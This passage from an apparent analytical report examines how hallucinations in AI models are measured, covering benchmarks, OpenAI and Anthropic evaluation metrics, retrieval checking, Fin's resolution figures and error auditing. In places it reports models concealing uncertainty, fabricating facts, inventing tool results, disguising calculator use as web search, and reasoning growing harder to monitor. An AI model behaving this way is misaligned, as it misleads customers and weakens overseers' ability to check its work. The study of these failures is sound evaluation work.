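The results also don't show how a model performs with search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates suit systems with search tools, because a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up. They also argue that a model needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, uses the example of a question about "MCP", which usually refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.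 A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. Both arguments are plausible, but the benchmark tests neither. A model that sensibly declines to answer when it has no documents may still misread a refund policy it finds through search.

Finally, the instruction to reply with the answer alone rules out hedging. A model trained with RLMF to add "I think" to doubtful answers would get no credit for doing so here.

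### Humanity's First Exam: easy questions, asked more than once

Artificial Analysis asks each question once. When it repeated the first version of the test ten times with a sample of models, their overall scores hardly changed. A model's answers to individual questions could still vary between runs, since errors on some questions can replace errors on others.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested this kind of consistency with much easier questions. People find its 544 questions easy, but the researchers built them from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged only 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

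Two very different models can both score 97% when each question is asked once. One always fails the same 3% of questions, so asking again doesn't lower its score. The other has a 3% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the question, so it would get five attempts in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ = 0.86). The drop that Kelly and colleagues measured means that the leading models are at least partly like the second. On roughly 11 questions in 100, they can answer correctly once and wrongly when somebody repeats or rephrases the question. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks therefore measure a model's best performance without revealing its worst.

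A shop that tests its assistant by asking 100 typical questions once each could see 97 right answers and fix only the other three. If the assistant were as inconsistent as these models, it would get about 14 of the 100 questions wrong for some customers. To find them, the shop would have to ask each question several times, in different words. Comparing several sampled answers can expose these occasional errors, but not the ones a model makes every time.

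The gap may be smaller for a text-only assistant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. A company whose customers send photos of damaged goods or receipts should include such photos in its repeated tests.

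## ChatGPT conversations: measuring false answers in use

OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so it can look for false answers in real conversations as well as in benchmark tests. It reports several measurements based on these conversations in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The measurements differ so much that percentages from different cards often can't be compared.

### A grader with web access

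For the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI tested its models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A second language model graded the answers because there were too many to check by hand. It split each answer into factual claims, checked them on the web, and marked errors as major or minor. For example, an answer that gives a phone's release date, weight and battery life contains three claims.

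OpenAI published these results for models that could browse the web:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is there because a model can make fewer errors just by saying less. gpt-5-thinking made slightly fewer correct claims per response than o3, but the difference is far too small to explain the drop in errors.

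To check the grader, people independently assessed claims that it had extracted. They agreed with it about 75% of the time, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. That is plausible, since looking up obscure facts is tedious work, but OpenAI was judging its own grader. And 75% is not high. If 4.5% of claims are wrong, a program that called every claim correct would agree with a perfect checker more than 95% of the time. (If the people mostly saw claims that the grader had marked as wrong, 75% would be more impressive.)

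Even a good grader distorts the measured error rate when few claims are false. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are false. A grader that catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones will flag 180 false claims and 196 true ones. The reported error rate is then 3.8% when the real rate is 2%, and more than half of the flagged claims are true. If a better model halves the real rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 2.9%. As models improve, the grader's own mistakes make up a larger share of the reported rate.

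### From claims to responses

The more claims a response makes, the more likely a customer is to read a false one. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false and the errors are independent, a response with seven claims has a 0.98⁷, or about 87%, chance of having no errors. About 13% of such responses therefore contain at least one false claim.

Errors often occur together. A model that misidentifies a product will probably get its price and weight wrong too. If 100 responses make seven claims each and 2% of claims are false, there are 14 false claims. They could all be in two responses or spread across 14, so anywhere from 2% to 14% of responses could contain an error.

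The GPT-5 figures don't contradict this, even though gpt-5-thinking's two rates are almost the same. OpenAI's 4.5% rate counts all incorrect claims, while its 4.8% rate counts only responses with a major error. The model made about 7.5 claims per response, so if errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Errors may also cluster in the same responses, which would explain some of the gap between 29% and 4.8%. The 4.8% rate therefore doesn't mean that 95% of responses were free of errors.

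OpenAI's measurement then changed. Aigazine, a news site, took the following figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2 that December:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The model in the first row had scored 4.5% and 4.8% in August. By December, its rate of incorrect claims had fallen by three quarters, while its rate of responses with a major error had risen by half. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain this, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error. The steep decline from o3's 12.7% to GPT-5's 4.5% and GPT-5.2's 0.8% is therefore partly an artifact. Comparisons within the December table are fairer, and they show that GPT-5.1 did worse than the model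 it replaced.

### Conversations that users flagged

In 2026, OpenAI's system cards reported a harder test. It uses ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The new model responds to the same conversations, and a grader checks its answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The second improvement is smaller because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Suppose a new model lowers the share of false claims from 10% to 8% but makes nine claims per response instead of seven. If errors are independent, the share of responses containing an error rises from 52% to 53%. A support assistant that adds details the customer may not want can therefore give as many responses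 with errors as before, even if its individual claims are more accurate.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) listed two metrics for this test, whether the response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so many of its responses must have avoided the flagged error but contained a different one. The larger models generally did better than the smaller ones, which matters to companies that choose a small model to save money.

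GPT-6 Astra improved on both metrics in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The gains were largest at the settings with the least reasoning and fastest replies, which a customer service chat is likely to use. OpenAI used the same test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two other models.

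OpenAI chose these conversations because a model had already failed in them, and it warns that it expects the error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use. This selection may also make the comparison between models somewhat unfair. Suppose two models each get five of 100 questions wrong, with no overlap. A test made from the first model's failures would give it an error rate of 100% and the second model a rate of 0%. The flags come from users of earlier models, so the newest model probably has some advantage of this kind, and OpenAI hasn't said how large it is.

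Users also can't flag errors they don't notice. Jake Moffatt had no reason to flag the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares when he read it, because it looked right. A test built from flags will contain many errors that users could recognize, such as a wrong fact about their own town, and few of the convincing errors that cost people money.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

OpenAI has another method, called deployment simulation, which uses a random sample of conversations rather than the ones that went wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

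1. Software picks random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Graders check the replies for a list of unwanted behaviors. The share of replies with a given behavior is the forecast for that behavior.
4. After the release, the same graders check the new model's real conversations, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

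One advantage of the simulated conversations is that they give the model few clues that it is being tested. When asked to sort conversations into real use and tests, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

Two of the behaviors on the list are similar to hallucination but not the same. "Conceals uncertainty" means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. "Fabricated facts" means presenting something as true although the model's written reasoning indicates that it isn't. The grader therefore reads the reasoning as well as the reply. If a customer asks whether a warranty covers water damage, and the model notes in its reasoning that the terms are missing but replies with a plain "Yes", it has concealed uncertainty, even if the warranty does cover water damage. If the model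 gives a false answer but shows no doubt in its reasoning, neither category applies. The simulation therefore measures how often the model expresses more certainty than its reasoning supports, not how often ChatGPT is wrong.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.4 and fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for four of the 20 behaviors. "Calculator hacking" means using the browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search.

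| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. But it also predicted a large rise in concealed uncertainty, which didn't happen, and a large drop in fabricated facts, which became more common. Its estimate of the rate of calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. Across all 20 behaviors, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. It was more useful for large changes. It was closer than the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

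That record matters for judging OpenAI's July 2026 prediction that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5, which is a small change. OpenAI called the change statistically significant at a threshold of 0.1 but did not correct for the number of behaviors it tested. If ten behaviors were tested and none had really changed, about one would still appear significant by chance.

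OpenAI also measured the simulation's own error by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, since it already knew the real rates. For this group of behaviors, the median error was a factor of 1.5. A behavior that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically show up as 15 or about 7. (In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), 1.5 is also the median error of the forecasts for earlier models, which is a separate measurement.)

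An error of that size doesn't rule out a 10% fall, because OpenAI compared one simulation with another, and an error that inflates both models' rates by the same percentage cancels out. But if the simulation overstated GPT-5.5's rate by 10% more than GPT-5.6 Sol's, the predicted improvement would disappear. The forecast is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is more open about its doubts. The same simulation predicted a fall of about 30% in how often the model misrepresents whether it has completed its work, and a change of that size is easier to believe.

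Williams and colleagues also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, conversations with file attachments, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. An airline's support assistant would normally run through the API, so conversations like Moffatt's are not in the data. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, but even a false statement that rare could hurt somebody, for example if it were about a drug dose.

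In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details had led its grader to report fabricated facts where there were none.

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. If a model stops writing down its doubts, graders that read its reasoning will measure a lower rate of concealed uncertainty, even though customers get the same overconfident answers.

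### A search tool that isn't there

OpenAI also uses a much simpler test. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

This is close to what happens when a support assistant loses its connection to the order database. The assistant should say "I can't look up your order at the moment" rather than make up a plausible delivery date. The test leaves out the standard instructions OpenAI gives the models in its own products to discourage this kind of deception. That makes the result more relevant to deployers that write their own instructions, because their assistants may also lack that protection.

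OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives one figure for hallucinations, 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do rather than about the world. OpenAI lists the figure under "alignment" and writes in the same section that Astra is three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities, which is about the ratio between the two percentages.

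The figure also changed during the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points" and that its changes were meant to give the best estimate. Noise of a few points can be as large as a 4% error rate, though it would hardly matter for a score of 80%.

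Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, objected that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items. The margin of error around 4.2% would be about two points either way with 500 items, but only about half a point with 5,000. Without the number, a reader can't tell whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% could be due to chance.

### Anthropic's honesty tests

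Anthropic's system cards instead report results from fixed sets of questions that test for different kinds of dishonesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the tests for Claude Mythos Preview, which newer Claude models have replaced.

| Test | What counts as success | Claude Mythos Preview | Best earlier Claude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard | Answering a hard factual question correctly, without web search | 60.1% | about 41% |
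| False premises | Rejecting a false assumption in the question | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| MASK | Not asserting, under pressure, something the model believes to be false | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Missing tools | Not pretending to have run a tool that isn't available | 84.8% | 61.8% |
| Missing context | Not inventing the content of an absent attachment or blank field | 93.8% | 80.8% |

The missing-tools test resembles OpenAI's broken search tool. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 26% of the prompts, apparently often because earlier models wrote out invented tool results as if a program had run. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 61.8%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more honest about its tools. The two laboratories' results can't be ranked against each other because their tasks and rules for failure differ.

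For factual questions, Anthropic uses a net score, as AA-Omniscience does. In the summary's figures, how often a model guesses depends heavily on the questions. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview was wrong on 27% of questions and unsure on 12.9%, so when it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 68% of the time. On ECLeKTic, a set of questions in 12 languages drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of those languages, it was wrong on 12.1% and unsure on 55.2%, which lowers that rate to 18%. A deployer that had seen only one of these results would badly misjudge how the model handles gaps in its knowledge.

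Fixed tests use a known number of prompts, such as 500 each for missing tools and missing context, and outsiders can run the public tests. But the prompts are chosen to provoke failures. A success rate of 84.8% on requests for unavailable tools doesn't show how often customers make such requests, so it can't show how often customers are misled. OpenAI can calculate that kind of rate from ChatGPT conversations, but outsiders can't.

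### Who can check the figures

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get evidence from real use, because the conversations are private. The company that sells the model therefore also selects the conversations, builds the grader and decides which results to publish. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts in advance, which is a real safeguard, and published both the forecasts that failed and those that succeeded. But outsiders still can't check the grader's labels.

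Williams and colleagues tested whether private data could be replaced with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. They replayed 100,000 of the conversations with three newer models. The resulting estimates missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, and without it the average error for behaviors such as concealed uncertainty rose from 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be chance. An outside auditor could use WildChat to notice a large deterioration, but not to confirm a 10% improvement.

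A deployer can measure false answers better than an outside auditor can, because it has its own customers' conversations. If its privacy rules allow, it can replay a random sample with a model it is considering and have staff check the answers against company policy. Staff who know the refund rules will often grade answers better than a language model with web access. If the true error rate were 2%, they would find about six false answers in a sample of 300. If they found none, they could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but at a 1% error rate, a chat that handles 10,000 questions a month would still give about 100 wrong answers a month.

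## Support assistants that answer from company documents

A deployer can measure false answers in its own conversations, and it also controls the documents that its assistant answers from. Air Canada's chatbot stated a rule that contradicted the airline's own page, and Cursor's bot stated a rule that was not on any page. An assistant that searches the documents before drafting an answer and then checks the draft against them could catch both kinds of error, but the two steps can fail in different ways.

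### One refund question, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's assistant: "I opened the headphones I bought three weeks ago. Can I get a refund?"

1. **Retrieve.** Software searches the shop's documents and finds the returns page, which allows refunds within 30 days. It may miss a second page, which excludes opened in-ear headphones for hygiene reasons.
2. **Judge whether the passages are enough.** With both pages, the answer depends on whether these headphones are in-ear, and the customer hasn't said. With only the first page, the assistant may wrongly assume that there are no exceptions.
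3. **Draft.** The model can misread even complete passages, for example by counting the 30 days from delivery when the policy counts from purchase.
4. **Check.** A second model compares each claim in the draft with the passages. It can let a false claim through, or flag a true one and block a good answer.
5. **Answer, ask or hand off.** Here the assistant should ask what type of headphones they are. It could instead guess, or send a human a question that one more message would have settled.

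None of these steps catches an outdated page. If the shop has shortened the refund period to 14 days without updating the page, the customer will get a false answer even if the search, the draft and the check all work.

The remedy is to maintain the documents. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that dates each refresh of the documents and searches only the latest version. This keeps deleted pages out of the answers, but the system can still draw on a page that is wrong on the live site.

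### When the documents are incomplete

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the second step in *Sufficient Context*, a study from Google and two universities that appeared at ICLR in 2025. They call the supplied text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the shop's outdated returns page is also sufficient.

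After Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly labeled 93% of 115 difficult test cases, the researchers had it label the texts. They then tested several models on 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique, where most questions require combining several facts. In Musique, 55% of the questions came with insufficient text.

Supplying documents raised accuracy, but it also made the models less willing to decline:

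| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of that drop is welcome, because the documents often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Even when the text was sufficient, wrong answers were usually more common than abstentions.

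The simplest fix, declining whenever the text is insufficient, would also withhold many correct answers. The leading models answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly, from memory, by filling a small gap, or by luck on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict how likely each answer was to be wrong, and withheld answers whose predicted risk was above a cut-off. The share of right answers among those given rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. In one setting, where Gemma got only 18% of all questions right, adding the label did not improve results. Training models on examples of "I don't know" was less successful, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

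A shop should probably be stricter than these results suggest, because the tests used public facts, many of which a model may have learned in training. If a model fills a gap in a shop's refund policy with what it learned in training, it is using other shops' policies.

The models in that study are now two years old, but better retrieval alone also barely reduced hallucinations in a newer experiment. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for customers of a referral program at the company T-Tech. They measured the hallucination rate as the share of text answers that a GPT-5.5 judge flagged. In 207 conversations that depended on the company's documents, replacing the search results with the correct passages lowered the rate only from 8.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-5.5 the whole document collection lowered its rate only from 17.5%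 to 17.1%. The judge also flagged answers that broke service rules, such as telling an invited customer about the inviter's bonus, and better documents can't prevent all of those.

Training made much more difference. The assistant's sources didn't fully support about a quarter of the factual claims in human operators' past replies. Operators could see customer records that the assistant couldn't, so training the model to imitate them would have taught it to make claims it had no evidence for. Stoianov and colleagues instead rewarded the model for making claims that its retrieved evidence supported, and for including operators' claims that it could verify.

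This training lowered the hallucination rate from 68.6% for the untrained model to 8.6%, but the share of responses that addressed what the customer needed fell from 89.0% to 71.5%. In an earlier comparison of rewards, rewarding only the inclusion of verified operator claims produced a hallucination rate of 76.7%, because the reward did not penalize invented additions. Rewarding only supported claims cut the rate to 24.8%, but the model addressed the customer's need less often (61.8%, compared with 86.8%).

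### Checking the draft

Fin, a support agent sold by the software company Intercom, has a second model check its drafts. Fin's *An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes the process. The second model checks each sentence against the sources and lists any they don't support, with reasons. The first model then rewrites the answer. If the draft hasn't passed after three rounds, a human takes over.

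In one example, a customer asked whether connecting two products cost extra. The first draft said there was no additional fee, although the sources didn't mention fees. The second draft left out this claim and referred questions about pricing to the support team. According to Fin, models in retrieval systems often wrongly treat the supplied documents as complete, as the first draft did.

Fin's researchers tested the loop on 148 known hallucinations. It removed 75% of them and sent 19% to a human, mostly because the documents lacked the answer. In the other 6%, the model reworded the false statement and the checker accepted it. These results probably overstate how well the checker works. It had found some of the 148 examples, so errors it can't recognize are likely to be underrepresented. The article also doesn't report how often the checker blocks a correct answer.

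The measured success of such a repair also depends on which model judges it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had three models judge the same rewritten answers. The share of answers judged to contain hallucinations fell by 28 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 21 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. Deleting unsupported claims removed more hallucinations than rewriting them, but it also removed true details from the same sentences. Another method replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu. The replacement was supported but no longer made the intended point.

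LinkedIn's results look better still. The share of responses containing a claim that the retrieved articles didn't support fell from 5.3% with plain retrieval to below 0.1% with the full system, which prioritizes those articles over the model's memory. But Wang and colleagues tested only 100 support interactions, running each several times. Repeated runs show whether the answers vary, but 100 distinct questions are far too few to establish a rate of 0.1% across LinkedIn's customers. In a separate test, the automatic evaluator matched human labels only 87% of the time.

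### Fin's published figures

All the figures in this table are Intercom's own.

| Version | Average resolution rate | Claim about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 23% | – |
| Fin 2, October 2024 | 51% | "Answer accuracy" of 99.9% |
| Apex 1.0, March 2026 | 67% | 65% fewer hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Apex 2.0 | 76% | 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0 |

Fortune (2024) reported the Fin 2 figures, and VentureBeat reported those for the launch and Apex 1.0. The last row comes from Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability*, which also describes the system's steps. Fin clarifies the question, searches for passages, ranks them with outdated ones lower, drafts a reply and validates it.

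Intercom trained Apex, its own answering model, with reinforcement learning based on how real support conversations ended. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) states that the previous answering model was Claude Sonnet 4.0. The 65% reduction is relative to the newer Sonnet 4.6, so it doesn't measure the improvement Fin's customers got.

Both reductions are relative, and Intercom gives no starting rate. If Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated in 5% of responses, Apex 1.0 would do so in 1.75% and Apex 2.0 in about 1.5%. If Sonnet's rate was 0.5%, Apex 2.0's would be about 0.15%. Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy*, a guide for buyers, advises counting any claim without a source as a hallucination. It gives hallucination rates of below 1% for advanced systems and 2–5% for standard retrieval, but doesn't explain where those ranges come from.

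Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* displays "99.9%" above the words "industry-low hallucination rate". Presumably this means that 99.9% of answers are free of hallucinations, but the page doesn't define the figure or explain how Intercom measured it. Fin handles more than two million conversations a week, so one false answer per thousand conversations would mean more than 2,000 false answers a week.

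According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page, the company counts a resolution when the customer confirms that Fin's answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. The second kind, an "assumed resolution", includes cases where the customer leaves in frustration. If a customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution.

The resolution rate also depends on which conversations the company counts. In July 2026, Intercom stopped counting those that Fin had no opportunity to answer, for example because the deployer's rules sent the topic straight to a human. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives an example in which Fin resolves 250 conversations under both definitions, but the rate rises from 33% (250 of 750) to 50% (250 of 500). This change may account for some of the rise from 67% to 76%.

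Two customers checked Fin's resolution rate themselves and got much lower figures than its dashboard showed. CraftedStays' *When Your AI Support Tool Isn't Actually Supporting Your Customers* compares a rate of 84.5% on the dashboard with 11% in the company's own count. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, a customer examined the 16 of 40 conversations marked as resolved and found that Fin hadn't solved nine of them, which lowers the rate from 40% to 17.5%. Both are small samples from dissatisfied customers, so they don't indicate Fin's typical performance, but they show that a rate that includes assumed resolutions can be far higher than the share of problems solved.

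### τ-bench: testing with simulated customers

Without access to Fin's conversations, outside researchers can test models on invented ones. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer, and the tested model is given a written company policy to follow and tools to look up and change orders. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The model passes a task if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the model's replies contain the required information.

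Because a support assistant has to get the same request right for many customers, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. *CAST* (2026) also uses it. To calculate pass^k, divide the number of ways to choose k of the successful attempts by the number of ways to choose k of all the attempts. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^1 is 75%, but pass^2 is only (6 × 5)/(8 × 7), or about 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Today's models are far more capable, but the measure is still useful.

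One newer version of τ-bench has a telecom setting in which the assistant must guide customers through fixing their own phones, and another, τ-trait, gives the simulated customers different personalities. However, *J-tau* (2026) reports that even after revisions, τ-bench contains some unsolvable tasks and its scoring method overrates some models. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real people.

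The success rule is a bigger limitation for measuring false answers. The software checks whether the assistant's replies contain the required information, such as a refund amount, but doesn't check them for false statements. An assistant could book Moffatt's flight correctly, quote the right fare, invent a rule about refunds, and still pass. A deployer that chooses a model by its τ-bench score should therefore check separately whether the model's claims are true.

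### When to hand off

After drafting and checking an answer, the assistant has to decide whether to send it. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, B the gain from a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one, and H the cost of handing the question to a human. H should be net of the gain from the human's answer. If the human's time costs $11 and the answer brings the company $5, H is $6.

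Answering is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average, and handing off is worth −H. Answering is better if

pB − (1 − p)L > −H

Adding L to both sides gives p(B + L) > L − H, so the assistant should answer if

p > (L − H)/(B + L)

With B = $5 and H = $6, the threshold depends on the loss as follows:

| Loss from a wrong answer | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|
| $10 | 27% |
| $50 | 80% |
| $200 | 95% |
| $1,000 | 99% |

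If a handoff has no penalty and a right answer earns 1 point, this threshold is L/(1 + L), the same as in Reinforced Hesitation. Adding a penalty for handoffs lowers the threshold, and if that penalty is larger than the one for a wrong answer, the assistant should always answer.

The 27% threshold would often be reckless. It is based on a wrong answer costing $10 in total, including the customer's irritation, the second contact to sort out the mistake and any loss of trust. Most companies would find that a wrong answer costs more.

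A clarifying question can be better than answering immediately or handing off. Suppose L is $200 and the assistant is 80% sure that the headphones are not in-ear. Answering is worth 0.8 × $5 − 0.2 × $200 = −$36, and a handoff is worth −$6. If asking raises p to 99% and we value the customer's lost patience at $1, asking is worth 0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $200 − $1, or about $2.

The rule requires the probability that an answer is true, but checking the answer against the documents only estimates whether they support it. Suppose 2% of a shop's refund answers rely on outdated pages. Even an assistant that never misreads a page is then right at most 98% of the time. A question with a $1,000 loss has a threshold of 98.9%, so the shop should hand off every such question or have someone confirm that the relevant pages are current.

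### Auditing for rare errors

A deployer has to check real conversations to estimate p or to find out whether the threshold works. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no false answers, the true rate could still be almost 1% at 95% confidence, because with a true rate of 1% the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if n conversations contain no false answers, the highest plausible rate r satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r is about 3/n.

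| Random conversations, no errors found | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fin advises buyers to audit at least 200 responses, but that is too few to confirm the sub-1% rate its guide gives for advanced systems. The LinkedIn test used 100 interactions, which would put it in the top row. These limits also depend on reviewers catching every error. If they miss a quarter, the limit for 300 conversations rises to about 1.3%.

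In T-Tech's larger audit, professional assessors reviewed 722 conversation segments and found critical errors in 0.7% of them, or about five. Stoianov and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.6%, so the true rate could be more than twice the measured rate.

Reviewers can find more errors in the same time by concentrating on doubtful conversations. *CARGO* (2026), a study of automatic graders for a technical support assistant, used a sample of 400 records that deliberately overrepresented cases where the search had found only weak matches. The error rate in such a sample is higher than the rate across all conversations, so the deployer has to reweight it. Suppose 10% of conversations have weak matches, and reviewers check 200 of these and 200 of the others. They find ten errors in the first group and one in the second. The raw rate is 11/400, or 2.75%, but the estimate for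 all conversations is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%.

Reviewers still need a random sample, because an outdated returns page closely matches a question about returns. They should check answers against the current policy, not just the retrieved passages, or they will miss the same errors as the checker.

### Complaints and resolution targets

Counting complaints is cheaper than an audit but misses most errors, because customers can report only the errors they notice, and some won't bother. For example, a customer may never find out that the assistant was wrong to say they couldn't have a refund. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a false answer, 30% of the affected customers notice, and 20% of those who notice complain. The company receives six complaints and might conclude that its error rate is 0.06%, when it is 1%.

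Repeat contacts are a better signal, but they depend on how soon the customer discovers the mistake. T-Tech counted customers who contacted it again within 48 hours, but Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chat, and used a form instead of the chat window. Under Fin's definition, that conversation would probably have counted as resolved.

A company that sets its support team a target for resolutions therefore rewards false answers that customers believe. A vendor paid per resolution can have the same incentive. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin gives an answer and the customer leaves, but nothing when Fin states that it has no answer or asks a clarifying question that the customer ignores. In the handoff rule, the vendor's B is therefore $0.99 and its H is zero. If a wrong answer costs the vendor an average of 10 cents in lost business, its threshold is 0.10/1.09, or about 9%,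 while the deployer's threshold for the same question might be 95%. The vendor's actual threshold would be lower still, because it is also paid for wrong answers that nobody questions.

There is no evidence that Intercom sets Fin's threshold this way. It has a reputation to protect, and it also charges $0.99 for handoffs that a deployer has built into a procedure. Deployers can add their own escalation rules, but it is harder for them to check how the model was trained. Intercom trained Apex on resolution outcomes and hasn't published how it scores a customer who leaves without responding. For Apex 2.0, it reports "confirmed resolutions", which avoids counting silence as success, but a customer who believes a false refund rule may well confirm that the problem was resolved.

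T-Tech's trial shows that a resolution rate can be a poor guide to errors. One version of its assistant closed 82.2% of conversations without a human and another closed 84.4%, but assessors found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's reviewed conversations and 0.9% of the second's. From the start, the company aimed both to close more conversations without a human and to keep critical errors below 5% of reviewed segments. An error limit like this prevents an assistant from raising its resolution rate by guessing, though 5% is generous for errors as costly as a wrong refund promise.

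## Health advice: where average reliability is not enough

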